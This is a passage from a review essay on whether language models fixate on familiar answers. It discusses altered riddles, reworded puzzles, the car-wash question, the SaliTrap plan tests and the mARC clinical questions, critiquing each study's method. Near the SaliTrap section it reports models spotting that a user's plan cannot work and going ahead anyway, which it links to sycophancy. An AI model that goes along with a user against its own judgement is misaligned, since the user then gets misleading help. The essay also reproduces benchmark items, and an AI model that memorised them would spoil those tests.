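Unlike the models, most of the people had no familiar answer to get past. Fascendini and colleagues discarded eight human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, so the human scores come from people who apparently did not know the originals. Someone who has never heard the cowboy riddle is unlikely to think of a horse named Sunday, so that idea can hardly keep them from the obvious answer.

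The study therefore doesn't show that people are better than models at dropping a familiar answer. People who know the cowboy riddle well might also bring up the horse. To test this, researchers could teach people the original riddles, wait a day and then give them the altered versions among other questions.

Another difference is that each person answered a mix of riddles and plain questions, whereas the models saw each question in a separate conversation. The people could therefore notice that some questions had no trick.

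Some of the wording also encourages a search for tricks. Nine of the 30 altered items still ask how something is possible, which implies that it seems impossible. It would be strange to ask sincerely how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. Seven more items end with "What am I?", the standard ending of a riddle. People read the same words and mostly answered literally, but they may have had less exposure than the models to riddles in this form.

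Several altered items also have more than one good answer. Something that "has keys and can open locks" might be a locksmith or a keychain. Fascendini and colleagues accepted any alternative that made logical sense. For the altered cowboy riddle, this included saying that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, so a model could follow the lure and still score a point. Models also did much worse on the altered riddles than on the originals when only the intended answers counted, so generous marking did not create the gap.

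No model used extended reasoning, which is the most important limit for the question of fixation. As with GPT-4 on the *Only Connect* walls, the results show which answers models give quickly, but not whether they would keep those answers if they had time to check them.

### The same logic in new words

Altering a riddle might make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this by also writing the altered problem in unfamiliar words.

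One of their 97 puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because that would leave the other two groups equal in size, at zero, and no series of meetings can make two groups equal.

Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the puzzle easy because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. In the reworded version, there are 31 fans of Spurs, 31 of Arsenal and 49 of Chelsea, and when two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third. The solution is the same, but the text no longer resembles the chameleon puzzle.

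All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell least, from 87.6% to 74.2%, while GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%. When the researchers reworded 64 of the easy puzzles, all nine models they tested did better. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%.

This is some of the best evidence that familiar wording can block an answer a model could otherwise reach. Both versions had the same logic, so a lack of ability cannot explain the whole difference. However, two of the models drafted the new versions, and some of these may be clearer than the originals, even though the researchers checked them. Models scored between 48% and 80% on the reworded puzzles, so they also made many mistakes that had nothing to do with familiar wording.

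Final answers can hide the influence of a remembered solution. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it reused the method from the original proof, found that the method no longer ruled out a single colour, and concluded that a single colour was possible without showing how the chameleons could reach it. Malek and colleagues read the full solutions and found that GPT-4o gave a wrong answer with a near copy of the original puzzle's solution on 31 of the 97 easy puzzles, and o1 did so on 22.

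### Altered puzzles with new tricks

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and tested eleven models. They report that the models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also state that people do better on the variants, but they give no human score.

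Some errors look like answers remembered from the original riddle. In a well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safest choice because they must be dead. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still chose the lions and said they would be dead or too weak to attack, although lions can easily survive three days without food.

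But the intended answer to this variant is the room of fire, because the text mentions a fireplace and the fire is supposedly inside it. A model that completely ignored the old riddle could easily miss this new trick. Fascendini and colleagues altered the same riddle more carefully by leaving one room empty, so that room is plainly the safest.

Another variant has a similar fault. In the original riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet, and the answer is that the river is frozen. The variant adds that the day is hot and rainy, which makes a frozen river a poor answer, and the intended answer becomes that the dog is bald. A model might get this wrong because it fixates on the frozen river or because it doesn't come up with the bald dog.

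The variants therefore measure two abilities, dropping a familiar answer and finding an unusual new one. The researchers don't report how often a wrong answer was the original puzzle's answer, which would have helped to separate the two abilities. The models were much less reliable on the variants than on famous puzzles, but the scores are a poor measure of fixation.

### A Monty Hall problem where switching is wrong

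In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, behind which are a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often and the car is then behind the other closed door. Most people think switching makes no difference.

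In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) wrote a version with the opposite answer. The doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay well to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart and randomly opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep. The contestant sees that the revealed sheep is the ordinary one.

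Suppose the game takes place 600 times, with the contestant's first choice hiding each of the three prizes 200 times:

- When the contestant has chosen the valuable sheep, the host can only show the ordinary one, which happens in all 200 games.
- When the contestant has chosen the ordinary sheep, the host can only show the valuable one, so none of these games fits what the contestant saw.
- When the contestant has chosen the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep about half the time, in 100 games.

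The contestant sees the ordinary sheep in 300 games and has already chosen the valuable one in 200 of them. Keeping the first door therefore wins two times out of three.

Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies, each with and without extended reasoning, and asked every question four times. Several models gave the classic advice to switch, though the researchers don't report how many. These models may have recognised the famous problem and reused its answer. But the sheep problem is hard even for someone who has never heard of Monty Hall, so some of them may have miscalculated instead.

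In the same study, Avena and colleagues disguised classic probability problems without changing the logic, and average accuracy fell by more than 20%. Malek and colleagues' models, by contrast, improved when the wording became less familiar. The results differ because the classic answer was still correct for most of Avena and colleagues' disguised problems. Whether familiar wording helps or harms a model depends on whether the answer it remembers is correct.

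### Is it rational to expect a trick?

When a text describes a cowboy riding into town on Sunday and asks how this is possible, it nearly always contains a trick. Given that training data, it is sensible for a model to answer as if there were one, and treating "Monday" as a slip might even be correct. People who keep using Luchins's long method can be defended similarly, on the grounds that their habit saves effort. In both cases, the argument is that the habit is worth having on average.

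Fascendini and colleagues consider this objection and reply that it doesn't matter whether the behaviour is called pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the models don't check whether the content calls for a trick. They dismiss the distinction too quickly, since a rational reader would use the content as well as the form.

*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) gives a formula for such a reader. It treats a message as an imperfect guide to what the speaker meant:

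P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely a given meaning was before the reader saw the message. The term before it is how likely a speaker with that meaning was to use exactly these words, including by mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model a version of the cowboy riddle. Of these, 990 mean the original, and 10 mean to ask about a cowboy who leaves on Monday. If one in 200 of those who mean the original writes "Monday" by mistake, about 5 people write it by accident and 10 write it on purpose. So when a message says "Monday", the sender is about twice as likely to mean the literal question as the original riddle, even though 99% of all senders meant the original.

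The result depends on how common slips are. If one in 20 people made the slip, there would be about 50 accidental Mondays and only 10 deliberate ones, and the model would probably be correct to treat the question as the riddle. If one in 100 made it, the two readings would be about equally likely.

The objection is therefore a reasonable defence of some answers to riddles with one small change, but a much weaker one when several details have changed. In Fascendini and colleagues' version of the echo riddle, the speaker has a mouth, ears and a body, and feels the wind. If each of those four changes were an independent slip with a chance of one in 200, all four would occur together about once in 1.6 billion messages. Correcting a typing error is therefore not a reasonable justification for still answering "an echo". Comparing riddles with one changed detail to riddles with several would show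 whether models account for the number of changes.

A reasonable guess about what the writer meant also doesn't justify a false explanation. A model that suspects "three days" should read "three years" in the lion riddle could say so and answer both versions. Instead, the models claimed that three days without food would kill or disable a lion. Mentioning a suspected mistake usually takes one sentence, although Fascendini and colleagues' instruction to give one definitive answer discouraged it.

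### When the model has read the altered fact

A model that answers immediately may have given too little weight to the altered word. This explanation is less plausible when the model writes about the altered fact and then disregards it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this behavior in models with extended reasoning.

One of their examples changes a famous problem about breeding rabbits, in which the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model raised this reading but rejected it as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual Fibonacci solution. Another problem included an explicit statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs.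 The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

The model rejected infertile rabbits because people seldom ask trivial questions, which is a version of the rational objection. But "permanently" is an unlikely slip for "temporarily", and nobody writes by accident that a puzzle is not the Tower of Hanoi. Changing these facts to fit a familiar solution is much closer to fixation than giving a quick wrong answer about a cowboy, because the model had the information it needed and still used the familiar solution.

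To find out how often models fail after understanding a change, Jang and colleagues used another model to check whether the early part of the working reflected the new conditions. On a set of altered problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B reached the right answer in only 49% of the attempts that passed this check. Some of the failures were probably ordinary mistakes in hard mathematics, so the failure rate is not a rate of fixation, but the result does show that a model can understand an altered condition at the start and still get the answer wrong.

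## Everyday questions where a prominent detail hides a requirement

The altered rabbit problem included the fact that ruled out the familiar answer. Everyday questions often leave such a fact out because people take it for granted. In one example that spread widely on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

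Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A few days later, the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time. The short distance is the red herring and walking is the lure. The *Only Connect* puzzle-setters planted *Churchill* to deceive, but nobody planted the distance for that purpose, and for most errands it would be the right basis for deciding.

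### Why "drive" can be right for the wrong reason

A model may answer "drive" because the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving regardless. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the same car wash separates these explanations, because the car is no longer needed. The model should now recommend walking if its first answer depended on that requirement, but will still recommend driving if it simply tends to.

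Both models get full marks on a test that contains only questions with a hidden requirement. The Stroop lists in which every word matched its ink had the same weakness. Li and colleagues therefore ran three experiments to test whether a model's answer changes when the requirement is removed. The last experiment uses closely matched pairs of questions.

### Changing the distance

The first experiment used seven models that anyone can download and run, so the researchers could calculate the probability of each answer directly. They asked the models about the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk if the distance is short and drive if it is long.

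The score in the table compares the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" on a logarithmic scale. Zero means the two are equally likely, and a positive score means "walk" is more likely. At +2.3, "walk" is about ten times as likely as "drive". The last two columns give the shortest distance tested at which the model preferred driving.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m away | Car wash, 10 m away | Drives for coffee from | Drives to the car wash from |
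|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

All seven models leaned more toward driving for the car wash than for the coffee shop, so the errand affected their answers. But the short distance outweighed the errand in six of them. Qwen3-32B favoured walking even when the car wash was a kilometre away.

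Li and colleagues conclude that the requirement shifts a model's answers by a roughly constant amount and does not override the effect of distance. The average shift towards driving ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 units across models. For Qwen3-8B, the shift varied with distance, averaging 4.9 units but measuring 8.8 at 10 metres. Still, the car-wash and coffee scores fell in similar ways as the distance grew, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

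A right answer can be misleading about how strongly the errand affects a model. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but the errand shifted its preference by an average of 2.5 units, about the same as for Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. Their answers differed because GPT-OSS-120B had hardly any preference for walking in the first place, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

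The researchers argue that if the requirement really determined a model's answer, the model would prefer driving equally strongly at every distance. That standard seems too strict. When the car wash is 10 kilometres away, the distance is a second reason to drive, so someone who knows that the car has to be there could reasonably become more certain as the distance grows. But a sensible solver should never prefer to walk, and six of the seven models failed even this weaker test.

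This experiment also comes closest to removing the red herring while keeping the requirement. When the researchers blanked out the distance or replaced it with a vaguer phrase, every model moved towards driving, so the short distance had been biasing them towards the wrong answer. The distance's influence relative to the errand's varied greatly with the replacement wording, so Li and colleagues draw only rough conclusions from this part.

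The researchers measured the probability of a one-word answer straight after the question, so the models wrote no working. These probabilities may be a poor guide to the advice a model would give in conversation. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, gave walking the higher probability even for a coffee shop 100 kilometres away. The results show a strong initial tendency towards one answer, but not whether a model would give the same answer after reasoning about the errand.

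### Which requirements models miss

The second experiment tested whether the problem extends beyond car washes. Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about shopping, travel, work and other everyday matters, and ran each one ten times on each of 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a prominent detail such as a low price or a short distance points to an option that can't work. The table shows average accuracy on these 142.

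| Hidden requirement | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method must be able to do the job | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A condition must hold | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| The business must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| A step or time limit must be met | The shop must be open | 81.7% |

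Models usually handled the other kinds of requirement but often missed the need to bring an object. GPT-5.4 scored 99.4% on questions about whether a method could do the job and 60.6% on questions about whether something had to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that chose to drive to the car wash in the first experiment, scored 31.7% on this second kind of question, so its earlier success evidently did not come from a general ability to recognize such requirements.

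It is less clear why these questions are so hard. In the car-wash question, asking whether to walk or drive draws attention to the car as a means of transport. Overlooking that the car is also the thing to wash would resemble the functional fixedness of the candle problem. But some of the difficulty may come from the short distance rather than the requirement to bring an object. Short distances misled the models more than any other kind of detail, and none of the questions about bringing an object used a low price as the red herring.

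Accuracy also seemed to improve when the misleading detail was weaker. For 19 of the situations, the researchers wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak misleading detail, and average accuracy was 70.0%, 76.1% and 84.3%, respectively. This appears to meet the fourth test of fixation, that a stronger misleading detail causes more errors. However, the weak version of the car-wash question puts the car wash about two miles away. Many people would drive that far for any errand, so a model could answer correctly without accounting for the need to bring the car.

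The set also included versions without the requirement, such as the trip to buy a gift card. Accuracy on these averaged 73.9%, which suggests that models often acted on a requirement that wasn't there. But the two versions differed by an average of about ten words in length, so other changes in the wording may have affected the answers.

### Scoring the two versions together

For the third experiment, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs. In one pair, the only change is from *couch* to *lamp*. A couch is too heavy to carry, so walking is a bad idea even over a short distance, but a lamp is easy to carry. The two versions of a pair differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word.

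The models chose between two labelled options and answered each question seven times. The researchers call the version with the requirement *active* and the version without it *removed*. They then calculated two probabilities:

- *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving, in the active version.
- *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it chooses the same action in the removed version, where the other action is better. This is the rate of over-application.

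The difference between them is the model's *selectivity*:

S = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always answers correctly has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, even though it answers every active question correctly. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, the researchers use (1 + S)/2, or *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions.

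GPT-5.4 chose the required action 92% of the time in the active version and 31% of the time in the removed version. Its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61)/2 = 0.805. A test with only the active questions would have scored it about 11 percentage points higher.

The last column of the table counts the pairs for which the model's most frequent answer was right in both versions.

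| Model | *p*<sub>A</sub> | *p*<sub>R</sub> | Selectivity | Pairs right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 64 |
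| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 41 |

All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but in 19 pairs it usually chose the same action even when the requirement had been removed. It would rank first on a test with only the questions where the requirement applies, but it ranks fourth when both versions of each question are scored.

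Selectivity counts these two errors equally, but they are not equally serious. Walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, whereas driving there to buy a gift card only wastes a little petrol. A model that leans towards the safer action may therefore give more useful advice than its selectivity suggests. Over-application matters here mainly because it shows that a correct answer to the active version can come from a general preference.

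### How people compare

Human raters chose the required action in 96.5% of ratings of the active versions and 9.8% of ratings of the removed versions, for a selectivity of 0.867. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, by a margin too small to mean much.

The comparison favours people, because the ratings used to score them also decided which questions went into the set. Five raters judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the intended answer to each version. The raters' selectivity therefore could not have fallen below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. The researchers dropped 41 of the 141 candidate situations, some because people disagreed about the answer. They acknowledge that the human figure is optimistic, and a fair comparison would need new raters who had not helped choose the questions.

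Raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while models had to choose one of the two actions. Some of the models' over-application may result from this restriction, since they had no option for marking both actions as acceptable.

### Do the missed requirements show fixation?

In CORE-100, too, the models did worst on the 16 situations in which something has to be at the destination. They chose the required action 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

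Li and colleagues say that leading models have not solved the car-wash problem, but results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action every time in these 16 situations, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 47%, and Llama 4 Scout 28%. The researchers collected the answers in July 2026, five months after the question became famous, so some models may have learned from discussions of it. Using pairs also helps here, because a model that had only learned to answer "drive" would score worse on the removed versions.

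When an added clause stated the requirement, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", every model answered correctly at least 95% of the time. Llama 4 Scout improved from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light grey cover, made almost no difference. The models could therefore use the requirement when it was stated, and their errors came from failing to infer it.

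That is close to fixation, but some doubt remains. The added clause supplies the missing fact, so it can't show that a model already knew it. It would be surprising if these models did not know that couches are heavy, but asking them separately would settle it. The wrong answers don't help either, because there were only two options and every missed requirement led to the lure. The matched pairs keep the short distance in both versions and remove the requirement from one, so they test whether a model's answer depends on the requirement. A direct test for fixation would keep the requirement and remove the short distance.

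### Plans that can't work

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models have the knowledge they seem to lack. Its test set, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items in which a user asks for help with a plan that can't work. In one item, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in a funnel with an open outlet. The funnel can take at most 8 kilograms per trip, and each trip costs 8 yuan. The user asks how many trips the worker needs and what they will cost. A model that only does the arithmetic would answer 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel.

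Other items involve a compass in a strong magnetic field, game tokens offered as payment in a supermarket, and a plan to raise the mark on a past exam by studying in the future. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not then produce the plan or the calculation.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of items. GPT-5.5 was next with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. All 12 failed the same 207 items.

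These scores do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept items that had already made a model fail. They used an AI model to write the questions and tried each version on one of four strong models. If that model spotted the problem too easily, they had the question rewritten to hide it better. They accepted an item only if most of five additional runs produced the same kind of failure. The four strong models were also among the 12 they later tested. The researchers say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are.

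SaliTrap also lacks versions in which the plan would work, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, so a model that called every plan impossible would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in tests containing only active questions.

### The effect of extra numbers

The items contain six distracting numbers on average, and models avoided the trap less often in items with more of them. The trend was similar for all four types of impossible plan. It fits the idea that numbers lead a model to calculate before checking whether the plan makes sense.

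Wu and colleagues describe this idea with a simple formula. Each added number multiplies the odds of avoiding the trap by e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is how distracting the number is. If λ were 0.1 for every number, six numbers would multiply the odds by e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 0.55. A model that would otherwise avoid the trap half the time would then avoid it about 35% of the time. The formula describes the trend but isn't evidence for it, because it assumes that λ is never negative, which means that extra numbers never help.

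The evidence comes from comparing different items, and items with more numbers may also have longer or more complicated stories, which could make the problem harder to spot. A better experiment would add numbers one at a time to the same funnel question and include a control version that adds the same amount of text without numbers.

### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

In many of the failures, the model pointed out early that the plan couldn't work and then helped with it anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its answers, while it noticed the problem and refused in 27.1%. So when it noticed the problem early, it still went ahead about 62% of the time. Wu and colleagues report 86.2%, but they leave out the answers in which the model refused.

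This behaviour differs from fixation because the answer already contains the better idea. It may instead reflect *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with the user. The two failures need different remedies, since help with finding the problem is unnecessary when the answer already identifies it.

Going ahead with the calculation may sometimes help the user. In the game-token item, the user has 280 yuan of shopping and a discount of 30 yuan. A model could reply that the supermarket won't take the tokens and that the bill will be 250 yuan. That reply gives the user everything they need, but the calculation could count as a failure under a strict reading of the scoring rules.

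Wu and colleagues retested the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was realistic, for example whether a funnel can carry sand. The models answered correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of the cases. The researchers conclude that the original wording suppressed knowledge the models had.

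That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers repeated only the questions on which a model's answer had already shown knowledge of the problem, so it's not surprising that the knowledge was there. The experiment left out the more important cases, in which a model did the whole calculation without mentioning the problem. DeepSeek R1 did this on 59.7% of the items, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 31.1%. If the models also had the relevant knowledge in those cases, the argument for fixation would be much stronger.

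Models may also have scored well on the short question by tending to answer "no", because every claim the researchers asked about was impossible. The researchers could have checked this by including true claims, such as that a bucket can carry sand.

### How the newest models do on easy questions

Tests that rely less on questions chosen because models failed them give a better picture of current models. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, including trick questions, that need no specialist knowledge. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The developers used to state on its website that this was better than any model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable with 81.9%, but they had crossed out that claim by November 2026. Nine people are too few for a precise human score, but the best models are clearly no longer far behind people on questions like these.

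Humanity's First Exam, a test from Google, measures how reliably a model answers easy questions. Kelly and colleagues organised its 544 questions into groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try.

Humanity's First Exam also favours questions that models get wrong, but much less strongly than SaliTrap does. Kelly and colleagues tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and people could solve it easily without special knowledge. A question that models nearly always answer correctly could therefore be included, while SaliTrap required repeated failures. This difference in selection probably explains much of the gap between the scores on the two tests.

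When the five best models had to be right consistently, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The weaker models were far less consistent, and one scored only 18.6%.

A fall like the one from 97% to 86% doesn't require any persistent mistake. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were random, it would get four questions in a row right 0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 89% of the time. Fixation should instead produce the same wrong answer on nearly every attempt. But the five best models gave a right answer at least once in every group, so they were not completely stuck on any of these kinds of problem.

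However, few of the 544 questions resemble the one about the car wash. Only 16 test common sense about the physical world, so a model could often miss hidden requirements and still score well overall.

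## Clinical cases written to trigger the wrong routine

The car-wash question relies on the everyday habit of choosing whether to walk or drive based on distance. Doctors have professional habits, such as suspecting bleeding in the brain and ordering a head scan when a patient on blood thinners becomes drowsy. Because these routines are usually right, they make good material for misleading questions.

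### How an mARC question works

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Medical Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (mARC), a set of 100 clinical questions written to trigger the wrong routine. The questions follow the multiple-choice style of the American medical licensing exam. In one, a patient on blood thinners has become less alert. The patient also has anencephaly, a birth defect that in this question means having no brain at all.

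Several of the same researchers analyse this question in a follow-up, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. It has three parts:

- The cue is the blood thinner, which makes a brain bleed come to mind.
- The habitual response is to order a head scan.
- The blocker is the missing brain, because a patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed.

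The cue is therefore misleading, and the scan is the wrong answer it suggests. The right answer is to gather more information, since something else must explain the drowsiness. OpenAI's GPT-4o got this wrong, taking the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording as a sign of a possible bleed, although any recording would be abnormal in a patient without a brain.

The blocker is so strange that someone who knows about anencephaly might reasonably suspect a mistake in the patient's record. Babies with the condition often have a brainstem, and nearly all die shortly after birth, yet none of the patients in mARC is a newborn or an infant. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases, but they wrote them to expose weaknesses in reasoning, not to predict how well a model would do in a clinic.

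Other questions tempt the solver to act when the right answer is to find out more first. Some give a test result close to the usual cut-off for treatment, then add a fact that makes this cut-off wrong for the patient. To make errors less likely to come from missing knowledge, the researchers kept only questions that at least two of a panel of three doctors thought reasonable for a new medical graduate.

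### The first results

Kim and colleagues gave the questions to five doctors and to models available around the end of 2024. The doctors averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and OpenAI's o1 with 48%. Several others did no better than guessing. Three models with special medical training scored close to zero, but their answers were off topic, so their scores are weak evidence about fixation.

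The researchers also measured confidence by asking each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and counting a model as confident if it kept giving the same answer. The four best models were overconfident, meaning they were wrong more often than their consistency suggested, and smaller models were worse. But the main results don't show how often the wrong answer was the lure, so this consistency is weak evidence of fixation.

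One of o1's mistakes looks more like fixation. In a question about an unreliable blood-pressure reading from an amputated limb, it followed the usual routine of measuring again. It justified this by claiming that special cuffs can take blood pressure on the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. DeepSeek-R1 also claimed that a forehead reading was possible.

However, mARC has no matched pairs. A version of the first question in which the patient has a brain would show whether a model's answer depends on the blocker. The models did much better on ordinary medical questions, but those differ from mARC's questions in too many other ways to isolate the blocker's effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established that mARC measures the Einstellung effect.

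### Newer models catch up with the doctors

Shidara and colleagues ran the same 100 questions on newer models and compared the models' scores with the same 66% average for five doctors. They set all the reasoning models to their highest effort setting. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, with 75%. GPT-5.1 avoided o1's mistake about the forehead and went by the patient's condition instead. Models without extended reasoning still did poorly.

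Claude's nine-point lead over the doctors was not statistically significant, so it does not show that Claude is better at these questions. The differences between the doctors and three other leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning, were not significant either. With only five doctors, the human average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%. Claude's range is much narrower, 74% to 76%, but it seems to reflect only how much the score varied when Claude repeated the same questions. The score could easily change by more than that on a new set of 100 questions.

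Even the order of the answer options can affect a model's score. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) independently ran mARC as part of a large collection of medical tests. Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs when they shuffled the options and by 2 points when they kept the order the same. The scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by 5 points with shuffling.

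The doctors also worked under harder conditions. They had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, while the models could reason at length. Three specialised in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology, but the questions also covered fields such as neurosurgery, eye disease and obstetrics. Time pressure may have made the doctors rely more on routine, as it did Luchins's schoolchildren.

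### The 20 questions that most doctors missed

Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less susceptible to the Einstellung effect than people. Their main evidence comes from the 20 questions that at least three of the five doctors got wrong. The doctors averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right (correct in at least 11 of its 15 attempts) on 55% of the 20 questions and reliably wrong on 25%.

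This comparison is unfair to the doctors because its questions were chosen based on their own mistakes. Some of those mistakes were probably bad luck, so selecting for them makes the doctors look worse than they are.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that all 100 questions were equally hard and that each doctor had a 66% chance of getting each one right. The chance that exactly three of the five would miss a given question is 10 × 0.34<sup>3</sup> × 0.66<sup>2</sup>, or about 17%. Adding the chances that four or all five would miss it gives 22%. The table compares the results expected from luck alone with the actual results.

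| | Luck alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Questions missed by at least three doctors | 22 | 20 |
| Questions missed by at least four doctors | 5 | 3 |
| Doctors' accuracy on questions that most of them missed | 35% | 36% |
| Doctors' accuracy on the other questions | 75% | 73% |

The match means the 20 questions are not good evidence of a weakness that doctors share, though it does not prove that the questions were equally hard. If a lure had strongly misled doctors in general, nearly all of them should have missed the same question, as all 11 Candidate Masters missed the shorter win in chess. Only three questions were missed by four or more doctors.

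DeepSeek-R1's results in the first study are consistent with this. It scored 51% on these 20 questions and 52% on the whole set, so they were about as hard for it as the others. A fairer test would give the 20 questions to a new group of doctors and count how often doctors and models each choose the lure. Choosing questions that Claude had missed would be just as unfair to Claude.

Some of the official answers could also be wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would make a model's answers vary, whereas DeepSeek-R1's were usually consistent. That argument is reasonable for vague questions but not for wrongly marked ones, because a model that gave the true answer every time would be marked wrong every time. However, they inspected the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most doctors missed, and found no systematic flaws.

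### Seen before, or just cautious?

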